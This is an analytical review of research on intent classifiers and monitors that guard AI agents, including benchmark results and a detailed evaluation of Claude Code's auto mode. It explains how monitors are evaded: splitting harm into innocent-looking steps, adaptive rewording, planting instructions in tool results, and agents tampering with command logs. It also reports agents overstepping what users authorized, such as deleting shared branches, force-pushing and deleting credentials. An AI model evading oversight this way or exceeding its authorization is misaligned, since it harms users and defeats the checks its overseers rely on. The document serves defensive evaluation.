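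*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on harmful tasks that used ten strategies, several of which present the harm as routine technical work. For agents running in Claude Code, each strategy's average attack success rate was between 38% and 54%. One of the ten states the harmful objective openly, so disguise may have added fairly little against these agents. Because the test measured agents rather than a classifier, it provides little evidence of how often a plausible lie gets past a classifier.

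The natural defence is to take the reason from a source the requester can't edit, such as the colleague's own calendar. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that the defences that hold up against adapting attackers tend to use properties they can't easily change, including where a piece of context came from.

A third experiment by Copty and colleagues gives some idea of how much trusted context helps. They simulated agents' responses to their benchmark requests with no protection, with DataFilter (a program that strips planted instructions from an agent's input), and with a filter that rewrites or blocks input according to the Intent Profile:

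| Protection | Benign requests fulfilled | Out-of-scope requests refused | Abusive requests refused | Malicious requests refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 97% | 49% | 85% | 44% |
| DataFilter | 90% | 67% | 90% | 66% |
| Intent Profile | 91% | 85% | 96% | 66% |

The profile helped most with innocent requests outside the agent's job. Against explicit attacks it did no better than DataFilter, and about a third of those requests were still at least partly fulfilled. Knowing an agent's purpose makes it easier to recognise an unsuitable task, but doesn't help detect a false statement about a suitable one.

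### Harm divided into ordinary steps

An attacker can evade an intent classifier that judges one request or action at a time by splitting a malicious task into parts that each look harmless. Someone can get around a limit on single refunds in the same way, by requesting several smaller ones.

AgentHazard contains 2,653 harmful tasks for agents that operate a computer, each divided into steps that look legitimate separately. Feng and colleagues gave the text of these steps to four guard models, which are classifiers trained to label text as safe or unsafe. They started with the first step and added the others cumulatively:

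| Guard model | First step flagged | First two steps | First three steps | All steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 4.11% | 11.61% | 22.04% | 27.03% |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 2.30% | 5.28% | 11.46% | 16.59% |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 1.36% | 3.58% | 9.52% | 15.30% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 0.87% | 3.51% | 10.32% | 16.21% |

The low figures for the first step aren't necessarily errors, since flagging a step that is innocent by itself would annoy the many people who ask for it honestly. The last column is much more worrying, because even the best guard missed 73% of the tasks when it could see every step. The three Qwen models scored almost the same despite differing in size, so Feng and colleagues suspect that the training data is the bottleneck.

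These results don't cover every intent classifier. The guards were content-safety models that read descriptions of tasks, with no record of what the agent did or what anyone had authorized. The test also included no harmless tasks, so it didn't measure the false-alarm rate.

The agent's behaviour contained further evidence. A judge model, Gemini-3-Flash, reviewed the actions of one agent in Claude Code and found harm in 33.5% of cases after the first step alone. However, the researchers had told the judge what the harmful objective was, which a company's detector wouldn't know.

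Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, provide a better test of reviewing the whole sequence. They built about 6,200 agent transcripts, some with harm divided over three to thirteen user requests and some with prompt injections, and compared 17 monitor configurations. Those that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 on divided harm (AUC is the same measure as AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5). This result is far more encouraging than AgentHazard's, though the two tests used different tasks and measures.

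A monitor can have a high AUC and still flag an attack too late to stop the harm. Pramod and colleagues therefore define a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to anything harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one transcript, the window opens at message 25, when the agent commits to sending a deceptive email, and closes at message 68, when it sends stolen data to the attacker. A flag at message 1 would interrupt the agent before it had done anything wrong, and a flag at message 71 would come too late.

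Let *t*\* be the position of the monitor's first flag and *W* the harm window. A good monitor maximises

P(*t*\* ∈ *W* | harmful transcript)

while keeping the chance of any flag on a harmless transcript at or below a chosen limit, which Pramod and colleagues set at 10%. By this standard, all the monitors located divided harm poorly. The window in those transcripts had a median length of 10 messages, compared with only 2 for injections, so the monitors weren't failing because the target was unusually small.

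Whole-sequence review therefore seems good at recognising a bad session but much less good at choosing when to intervene. That may be enough for an investigator who reads sessions afterwards, but not for a classifier that has to block a transfer. The transcripts are also probably less varied than real sessions, because a single model, Gemma 4, wrote most of the agents' messages and simulated many of the tool results.

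Giving a monitor more history may not be enough either. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Hills and others in which an agent spread a hidden side task over several code changes. Monitors that were only given more history missed it, and only one that tracked growing suspicion caught it.

### Suspicious words in innocent sentences

Prompt injections in training data often share certain words, and a classifier can learn to react to those words instead of to the meaning of the request. This causes misses when an attacker words the same request differently, and false alarms when an innocent person uses one of the words.

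*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) gives the example of a programmer who asks whether she can ignore a warning in her code. ProtectAIv2, one of the leading guards at the time, labelled her question an injection because it gave too much weight to the word "ignore".

The NotInject test set measures how often classifiers flag harmless text because it contains words typical of attacks. To build it, researchers listed candidate words by comparing how often words occur in attacks and in ordinary text. A language model and three human reviewers then narrowed the list to 113 trigger words. The same model wrote 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of them.

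All four open-source guards in the test scored below 60% accuracy on NotInject. Since everything in NotInject is harmless, each guard wrongly flagged more than 40% of the sentences. Two other guards, LakeraGuard and LlamaGuard3, did much better on NotInject but were weaker at catching attacks. The guards date from 2024, and Li and Liu chose the sentences to be difficult, so the false-alarm rate on a company's ordinary email is probably below 40%.

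Training on hard cases can reduce this problem. Li and Liu trained a guard, then tested it on each token in its vocabulary separately and noted which ones it classified as attacks. A single token can hardly be an attack, so these labels exposed the guard's biases. They added 1,000 harmless sentences containing those tokens to the training data and trained again. The new guard, later renamed PIGuard, averaged over 83% accuracy across attacks, ordinary text and NotInject, well ahead of the other open-source guards. *CAPTURE* (2025) takes a similar approach for particular subjects, with separate guards for Python, films and stocks.

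PIGuard no longer flags text just because it contains "ignore", but it still has no information about what an agent is supposed to do. Copty and colleagues tested whether it could separate malicious requests from all others in their benchmark, where suspicious-looking text may be legitimate material for a security agent to analyse. Its F1 was 36.8%, slightly below that of the general language model that also had no information about the agent. This low score reflects the limits of judging text alone more than how well Li and Liu trained PIGuard.

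### A judge influenced by what it reads

A language model that judges an agent's behaviour can be swayed by how the evidence is written, much as a teacher may give a weak essay a better mark because it has a confident introduction. The model receives the evidence as text, often written by the very person or agent it is judging, so the wording can change the verdict even when the agent's actions are the same.

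In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) illustrate one such failure with requests for credit card details, including one in which the card's owner is fictional. In the guard models they examined, the phrase "credit card details" largely determined the verdict, and moving it within the sentence could reverse the decision. They attribute this to how most guards are trained, which rewards a correct one-word verdict whether or not the model accounts for the rest of the text.

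Their alternative, LLaDA-Guard, asks which label explains the text better:

1. The software hides some of the words in the text *x* that it is judging.
2. The model estimates how likely the hidden words are if the text is safe, and again if it is unsafe.
3. The software repeats this with different words hidden and combines the results into *s* = log *p*(*x* | unsafe) − log *p*(*x* | safe).
4. If *s* is above zero, the software labels the text unsafe.

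When LLaDA-Guard judges a model's reply, only the words of the reply count towards *s*, so an alarming question is less likely to decide the verdict on a harmless reply. But the question is still part of LLaDA-Guard's input and could influence the verdict.

LLaDA-Guard was also less overconfident than Qwen3Guard. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was 0.0875, compared with 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard. This matters if a company has people review only the cases the classifier is unsure about, because nobody will check its confident mistakes.

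Another response is to judge what the agent does rather than any explanation given for it. Pramod and colleagues found that monitors judging the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.99 on prompt injection, while those judging the content of the conversation reached only 0.52. The harmless transcripts also contained planted instructions, which the agent had refused to follow, so both groups contained malicious content and only the agent's behaviour distinguished them.

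The 0.52 partly results from that design, since a security team may well want an alert about an injection that failed. But a detector that decides whether to stop the agent must determine whether the agent is obeying the injection. Anthropic applies a similar idea when it withholds a coding agent's explanations from its classifier. Judging actions still leaves the attacker some influence, because he may have shaped the wording of a command or chosen an action that looks routine.

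### What happens when testers adapt

Most evaluations use a fixed set of attacks that are not tailored to the defence being tested. In an adaptive test, the tester observes how the defence responds and revises the attacks. This is closer to what a real attacker would do if he could try repeatedly, although he may have less time, money or access than a research team.

A near-zero attack success rate on a fixed test is weak evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and against attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* reports that another 2025 evaluation, by Zhan and colleagues, got past all eight injection defences it tested more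 than half the time. The defences were of several kinds, so these figures are not miss rates for intent classifiers in particular.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, measured a smaller gap. They averaged the success rates of the most effective attack against each defence. For agents running on Qwen3-4B, a small model, this average rose from 21.7% in fixed tests to 41.8% in adaptive ones. On a second model, it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

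Some of this increase may come from the choice of test cases rather than from adaptation. The fixed tests used 420 cases, while the adaptive tests used 40 that the researchers had selected as vulnerable, because running every attack on every case was too expensive. Still, PIGuard was one of three defences that did well on the fixed attacks, and adaptive attacks against this group succeeded up to 50% of the time. PIGuard's training on trigger words fixed the fault of flagging innocent questions, but a guard without that fault can still miss a reworded attack.

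Training an agent on attacks from an adaptive tester doesn't automatically protect it against new kinds of attack. In a pilot experiment by He and colleagues, an automated attacker kept returning to two successful patterns. After an agent was trained on the attacker's output, the success rate of a family of attacks it hadn't been trained on rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

Comparing the next action with the user's task worked better. In a separate comparison, the researchers trained agents on attacks with and without a step of reasoning about whether the proposed action follows from that task:

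| Agent | Unfamiliar fixed attacks succeed | Adaptive attacks succeed | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No added training | 33.3% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Trained on attacks | 19.6% | 40.0% | 49.5% |
| Trained on attacks, with task reasoning | 4.19% | 27.5% | 54.6% |

More than a quarter of the adaptive attacks still worked against the last agent, which would have looked nearly safe in a fixed test. The full system, RETA, also rewards the simulated attacker for variety during training. It kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%, with averages of 2.92% and 3.75% on the two models.

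RETA trains the agent itself rather than a separate classifier, but it relies on a judgment of purpose, so it is good evidence that such judgments can withstand some adaptive attacks. That evidence is limited, though. If each attack ran on the same 40 cases, those averages amount to about 7 and 9 successes in 240 attempts. Someone who studied RETA for months might also find an attack that isn't among the six.

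A low attack success rate may also mean the tester was weak. *RAISED* (2026), which presents another way to train agents to resist injections, reports an adaptive test in which the attacking program rarely received a signal it could learn from. The paper says this failure is not evidence of robustness, and it limits its claims to fixed attacks.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from models. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When ordinary code checked each response before delivering it, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. This task is presumably easier, because software can search for a known secret without judging anyone's intent.

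### Does the possibility of deception settle the question?

Zaitsev told VentureBeat that reading intent isn't a solvable problem because language allows deception. OpenAI comes close to agreeing, writing that for a filter trying to recognise these attacks, finding malicious input is "the same very difficult problem as detecting a lie or misinformation", and that the filter often lacks the context it needs. But OpenAI calls the task difficult, not impossible, and a company can supply some of the missing context. For example, the scheduling agent can't tell from a message whether the colleague agreed to move the meeting, but it could ask her.

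Even when deception is possible, its success rate can vary widely. Adaptive attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, but less than 10% of the time against RETA, although deception was possible in both tests. OpenAI says that most of the attempts it knows of to make ChatGPT pass secrets to outsiders fail because the agent refuses. It doesn't say what share fail this way, and it can't count attacks it never noticed, but Zaitsev gives no rate at all.

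His argument does show that if a classifier decides from text alone and would accept an honest person's explanation, it isn't guaranteed to block a liar who gives the same one. A low miss rate may not be enough when a single successful attack would be intolerable, especially if the attacker can retry.

Evidence from actions can mislead too. An attacker can split a harmful task into steps that look ordinary, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face case tampered with the record of their commands. Still, lying is usually much easier than falsifying a protected log, which is a good reason to give the log more weight.

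OpenAI and Zaitsev agree more on how to respond to deception. Zaitsev would control which actions the company allows, and OpenAI wants to limit the damage when deception succeeds. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service employee whose employer caps the refunds she can give because it expects some customers to mislead her.

The cap limits the cost of each lie, but she still has to decide which claims below it to accept. Some customers who say their parcel arrived late will be lying, but paying them may cost the company less than refusing all the honest ones.

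## How well has an intent classifier worked in a deployed coding agent?

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, probably has the best-documented intent classifier in everyday use. The classifier is part of auto mode, a setting in which a language model approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the first preview came out on 24 March and the general release on 10 July. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several subscription plans.

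Without auto mode, Claude Code normally asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic found that users accepted 93% of these requests, and it worries that people stop reading them. Users who tire of the requests can turn off the checks or confine the agent to a sandbox, but a sandbox takes work to configure and interferes with tasks that need the network. Anthropic built auto mode mainly for people who would otherwise turn off the checks.

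The engineers had a log of internal incidents that they wanted to prevent from happening again. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the same code) from a shared server. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager, meaning that the agent is trying to help but does more than the user would approve of.

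### How auto mode reaches a verdict

Many actions never reach the classifier. Auto mode always allows a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading files and searching text. It also follows rules the user has set, except those broad enough to let the agent run any code, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

The agent can also edit files inside the project without review. Anthropic reasons that checking every edit would slow down routine coding, and that users can inspect the changes later with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of the code. The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

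Suppose a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent prepares a command that would delete several of them from the team's server:

1. The software sends the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, including the proposed command.
2. The classifier answers with a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking.
3. If the answer is to allow the command, it runs. Otherwise the same model gets the same input again, with an instruction to reason carefully before it decides.
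4. The classifier checks the command against a list of things to block, then against a list of exceptions, and then against what the user authorized. This command destroys shared work, no exception covers it, and the user may have meant only the branches on her own machine.
5. The software blocks the command and gives the agent the reason. It also tells the agent to look for a safer way to do the job and not to work around the block.

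Auto mode stops the agent and asks the user to step in after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in one session. If no user is present, it ends the session.

The default list has more than twenty block rules, which cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security settings, trusting outside code and skipping review. By default the classifier trusts only the code repository where the session began, though a company can add its own servers. Some of the rules are fine-grained. For example, the default rules that Willison (2026) published in *Auto mode for Claude Code* let the agent install software packages that the project already lists, unless the agent has edited the list during the session.

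An agent can also hand part of its work to a second agent. The second agent receives the first one's instructions as if a user had written them, so every task would seem authorized to a classifier that looks for the user's permission. Auto mode therefore checks the task before the handover. It also reviews the second agent's actions when the work comes back, in case something that agent read hijacked it, but this review only attaches a warning.

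### What the classifier doesn't get to read

Anthropic removes tool results, as well as the agent's own prose, from the classifier's input. Tool results are the main route for prompt injection, so removing them keeps planted text from reaching the classifier directly. If the agent follows an instruction in a file to send the project's passwords to an outside address, the classifier receives the attempt to send them, which the user never requested, but not the file's instruction.

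The drawback is that the classifier can't check what the agent has found out. If the agent cancels a job called "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the name in a search or made it up. Anthropic accepts this in return for better protection against prompt injection.

Anthropic tested this choice by varying what the classifier received. When the classifier also received the agent's prose and the tool results, it did worse on overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to judge and gives the agent less room to influence the verdict. When the classifier received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

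The result with tool calls alone is what one would expect from the example of the 1,000 identical refunds. Anthropic gives no error rates for the versions it rejected, so it isn't clear how much the user's messages helped.

### What Anthropic measured in March

Anthropic tested the system on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents. The second was 52 real overeager actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many disguised.

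| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real) | Overeager actions missed (52 real) | Leaks missed (1,000 synthetic) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only what the first stage has flagged, so it can release an action but can't catch one that the first stage let through. Let *m*₁ be the first stage's miss rate and *m*₂ the share of flagged harmful actions that the second stage releases. The whole system then misses

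*m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁)*m*₂

Anthropic's figures imply that *m*₂ is about 11% for overeager actions and 4% for leaks. The second stage releases about 95% of the false alarms, which cuts them from 850 to 40 per 10,000 actions. Few developers would put up with 850. But the second stage also more than doubles the misses, so whether it is worth using depends on how common dangerous actions are and how much damage they do.

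A false alarm causes fairly little disruption in this product. The agent is told why the action was blocked and usually finds another way, so the user may not notice.

The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4% because it comes from only 52 cases, of which the classifier missed about nine. In a random sample of that size, nine misses would be compatible with a true miss rate between roughly 9% and 30%. But this sample wasn't random, because it included only actions that people had noticed, and the classifier may do worse on those that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage, so the classifier may do somewhat worse on new ones.

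The 0.4% false-alarm rate may be too low, because Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 10,000 tool calls were file reads and project edits, which run without being judged by the classifier. If half of them were, the rate among the judged actions would be 0.8%, which is still low. The rate could also be higher for other users, since Anthropic's employees may be better than most people at telling a coding agent what they want.

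In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. For example, one user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the existing history. The classifier counted the request as permission, although the user hadn't mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier applied that approval to the new action.

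Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but it hasn't found a wording that helps more than it hurts. This is unsurprising, since some people who ask for a pull request to be cleaned up do want the history rewritten. Chen and colleagues also found that models had far more trouble with scope and consent than with explicit rules. The hard part of judging intent in this product seems to be deciding how far an honest user's vague permission extends.

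### An independent test with far more misses

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on vague permissions. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The requests vary in how explicit they are, how many things they could refer to, and whether they concern a test system or a live one. Each comes with a fixed list of what the user has authorized. For example, "Cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" authorizes cancelling that user's job for that ticket, but not a colleague's job with nearly the same name.

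The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Another Claude model compared each action with the list. A person checked 50 of these judgments and agreed with 44.

| | Unauthorized actions allowed | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| All 253 actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the classifier judged | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
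| The 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

The result in the middle row is worse than its miss rate alone suggests. The classifier blocked 30% of the unauthorized actions it judged and 32% of the authorized ones. Its miss rate (70%) and false alarm rate (32%) therefore add up to 102%, about the same as the 100% expected from blocking actions at random. The sample is small, and agents retried some legitimate commands after a block, which added to the false alarms. Even so, these data give little evidence that the classifier could tell unauthorized actions from authorized ones.

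I suspect the main reason is missing information. The agent usually has to use tools to look up whether a job belongs to a colleague, and Anthropic withholds the tool results from the classifier. This protects the classifier from planted text, but it also hides whose job it is. Ji and colleagues similarly argue that verifying authorization would require reasoning about the state of the environment, which the design avoids.

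Without those facts, the classifier may have judged actions by how risky they looked. On test systems it blocked 12% of unauthorized actions and 9% of authorized ones. On live systems it blocked 25% of unauthorized actions and 35% of authorized ones. Blocking more actions when the stakes are higher is sensible, but the classifier was no better at telling which actions the user had permitted.

Auto mode made little difference to the outcome. The agent finished the job without touching anything it shouldn't in 38 of the 128 tasks with no checks, and in 42 with auto mode. Ji and colleagues ran each task only once per setting, so the gain of four tasks could easily be due to chance.

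File edits made up 36.8% of the actions, and auto mode allowed every edit because edits inside a project skip the classifier. This result is partly due to how Ji and colleagues built the test. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it edited a local file that listed them, and the benchmark counted that as deleting the files. In most companies, editing such a list would not delete the files.

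But some teams control live systems through project files, and software automatically applies every change. The gap matters for these teams, and version control may reveal the mistake only after the damage is done. Deleting stored files accounted for 84 of the 142 unauthorized actions, and auto mode missed 78 of those. It missed 37 of the 58 (64%) in the other three kinds of task.

### How 17% and 81% can both be right

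Different mixes of cases in the two tests could explain most of the gap, even if both results are correct. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of obvious oversteps and 80% of subtle ones, where the permitted and forbidden targets have similar names. If one overstep in ten is subtle, its overall miss rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 80% = 17%. If all are subtle, it is 80%.

These numbers are invented, but the two tests did differ in roughly this way. Anthropic collected actions that had alarmed somebody. Ji and colleagues placed authorized and unauthorized targets side by side and counted any action on an unauthorized one. They say their rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%. The cases in their test were harder to tell apart. Greater leniency by the classifier would not alone explain the difference, because the false-alarm rate was also far higher in their test.

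So the more relevant test for a company is the one that more closely resembles its own work. A lone developer's work on a small project is probably closer to Anthropic's data, while the work of a team whose members run hundreds of similar jobs on one cluster may be closer to AmPermBench.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents overstep, which neither miss rate shows. It covered about 7,500 runs on harmless requests, with permission checks switched off. Claude Code and two similar agents overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the agent and model. OpenHands, an agent that asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy up, and it also deletes the only copy of the passwords for a live system.

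In one set of paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the request included a paragraph that spelled out what the user consented to. When Qu and colleagues removed that paragraph, it overstepped in 17.1% of runs. This figure is unrelated to Anthropic's 17%, which is the share of overeager actions that the classifier missed. The difference between the paired scenarios suggests that users can prevent many oversteps by stating the limits of a task, so that a classifier doesn't have to infer them.

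### Is the classifier better than a person?

A classifier that misses 17% of dangerous actions may still be an improvement if people miss more. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how often people approve dangerous actions, with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. While each tester did coding work with Claude Code in a test environment, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

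The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked it in 937, or 89%. These are the counts for each combination:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers would have added little as a backup, since they caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed (right-hand column). They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

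The testers had less reason to be careful than a developer at work, because none of the code was theirs. But they knew someone was evaluating them, though not for what. Anthropic's data on real users suggest the result isn't just an artefact of the test. Users approve 97% of ordinary permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks switched off.

The 89% applies to commands chosen to be clearly dangerous, so it doesn't conflict with the 30% in AmPermBench, where the danger depended on whose job the agent was cancelling. The experiment also measured only misses, and Anthropic's August article gives no new false-alarm rate. The article reports that people reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they aren't always inattentive. They may be much better at judging one plan than the fiftieth command in a series.

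Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

This is weaker evidence than the experiment. The users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged more trivial incidents in auto mode, auto mode's percentage would fall even if it prevented no harm.

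At Gusto, an Anthropic customer, the auto mode classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions, which Anthropic offers as evidence that auto mode works. That may be right, but a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would also produce blocks in about 10% of sessions if each session had about 26 harmless actions and the errors were independent. Someone would have to examine the blocked actions to know whether the blocks were justified.

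### Tests with deliberate attacks

Anthropic also ran a two-week trial with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mostly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository is public and how the company wants its data handled.

Apollo repeated the test on attacks it had withheld from Anthropic. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and withheld attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that this isn't the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

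The result on withheld attacks is encouraging because it means Anthropic fixed more than the examples it was shown. It also fits the explanation of the AmPermBench results, since the improvement came largely from information about the environment. But Anthropic doesn't say whether false alarms also rose, so the classifier may have caught more attacks partly because it was stricter. The comparison also uses the same attacks before and after the changes, so it doesn't measure how well attacks designed against the stronger classifier would work.

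For prompt injection, Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 scenarios ten times each. A successful attack would have led to something irreversible, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and Auto-review is its closest equivalent to auto mode:

| Agent and models | Automatic review on | No checks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0.09% on average |
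| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the Claude models in auto mode. This is a very good result for Claude Code as a whole, but it is almost no evidence of how well the classifier works, because the models refused nearly all the attacks themselves and left auto mode hardly any to stop. With no checks at all, the attacks worked 0.09% of the time, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. Auto-review had far more attacks to stop, and it cut the number that succeeded from 137 to 42.

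The 720 attempts also make the test look more precise than it is. They were ten runs each of only 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario will tend to end the same way. If all 720 had been independent, zero successes would put the true success rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. With the 72 scenarios as the sample instead, up to about 4% of similar scenarios could still succeed.

Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt them to any of the models in the table, so the test was closer to a fixed benchmark than to an attack by a determined attacker. On 26 August 2026, the security researcher Rehberger reported an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that worked in 60–80% of a small number of runs, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

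The comparison with Codex is out of date because OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Anthropic notes that the new version could change the results. Trajectory Labs used its own software to connect both agents to a browser, so the test left out the protections in each company's own browser extension.

*Ajar* (2026), an independent study of how much freedom various defences leave to agents, tested auto mode by instructing Claude Code to propose particular tool calls and recording auto mode's verdicts. Auto mode blocked some of the calls when the researchers put the instruction in the system prompt, but allowed every call they tried when they put the same instruction in the user's message.

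That is largely how the design should work, since permission comes from the user's message. It also means auto mode gives little protection against a user who shouldn't be asking, or one who pastes in instructions without reading them.

Anthropic has since changed the classifier so that it should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. The classifier no longer has to interpret the user's consent for these actions, which is the step it most often got wrong. It still has to recognise that an action is a leak, so blocking one depends on correct classification.

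### Willison's objections

Simon Willison has been the most prominent critic of auto mode, and his objections have changed with the evidence. On the day of the preview in March, he wrote that he was unconvinced by AI-based protections against prompt injection because they are "non-deterministic by nature". He wanted a sandbox that uses fixed rules to restrict access to files and network connections. He also pointed out that the default exceptions let the agent install the packages a project lists, and that one such package, LiteLLM, had been compromised that morning.

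I think the example is a stronger objection than the principle. A perfectly repeatable classifier would also have allowed the installation, because the rules permitted it and nothing in the command showed that the package had changed. The large gaps in auto mode's record arose because the classifier misread what users had consented to, lacked facts about the environment, or never received the action. None of them seems to come from random variation.

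By August, Willison (2026) had come to accept part of Anthropic's case. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, he "absolutely" agreed that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day. But he noted that it would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection.

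Willison's main example in August was again a software package, but a malicious one whose instructions looked like an ordinary set-up step. He couldn't see how any version of auto mode would protect against it. That may be too pessimistic, because under its rules the classifier should treat packages that the project doesn't list as suspicious. But if the user has asked the agent to follow a package's instructions, the classifier would need information about what the code does, which isn't in the user's message or the command. Willison recommends keeping agents away from data and tools that a tricked agent could use to cause harm.

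Anthropic's own advice is similar. In March, Anthropic said auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and no substitute for such review on high-stakes infrastructure. In August, it still recommended that people review changes to important live systems themselves. It also warned, in documentation that Willison quoted in March, that the classifier may let risky actions through if the user's intent is ambiguous or if the classifier lacks context about the environment. Ji and colleagues tested those two conditions a month later.

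### Since the October rollout

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on three of its plans. In newer versions of Claude Code, sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan unless a setting changes this, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Many more people now depend on the classifier, most of them probably without having chosen it.

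There don't seem to be any independent error rates yet for the version they are using. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a study of approval systems for coding agents, ran a recent version of Claude Code for comparison, but with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so its results describe Anthropic's rules as applied by a different model. The study does confirm that file operations that Claude Code already allows inside the working directory still skip the classifier, so the gap that Ji and colleagues found in April was still there in the autumn.

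Anthropic has been more cautious with Claude Duet, an agent that works through people's email and other accounts while they are away. Duet has a similar check of whether each action matches the user's intent, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) reports that every payment also needs the user's approval. Duet may not trade securities or move money between bank accounts even with approval. Anthropic says it will keep adjusting how often Duet asks for approval, because people who get too many requests learn to tap through them.

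## What is gained by combining intent judgments with fixed controls?

Claude Duet is not allowed to move money between bank accounts, even if its intent check would approve the transfer. A ban like this is a fixed control, a rule that ordinary software enforces the same way every time. The ban still holds when someone fools the intent check, and the intent check may catch a harmful email that no ban covers. Engineers combine the two in several ways, which differ in what they guarantee and how much useful work they prevent.

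### A classifier inside fixed limits

In Google's Chrome browser, fixed limits restrict which websites an agent can reach, and a separate model judges what it does there. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes the design. Suppose a user asks the agent to find a recipe on one site and order the ingredients from another:

1. A gating function picks the sites that are relevant to the task. It separates those the agent may only read, such as the recipe site, from those where it may also click and type, such as the shop.
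2. The browser withholds content from every other site, including advertisements embedded in an allowed page.
3. The planning model reads the allowed pages and proposes an action, such as adding flour to the cart.
4. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, decides whether the action serves the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but no raw web content, so planted text can't reach it directly.
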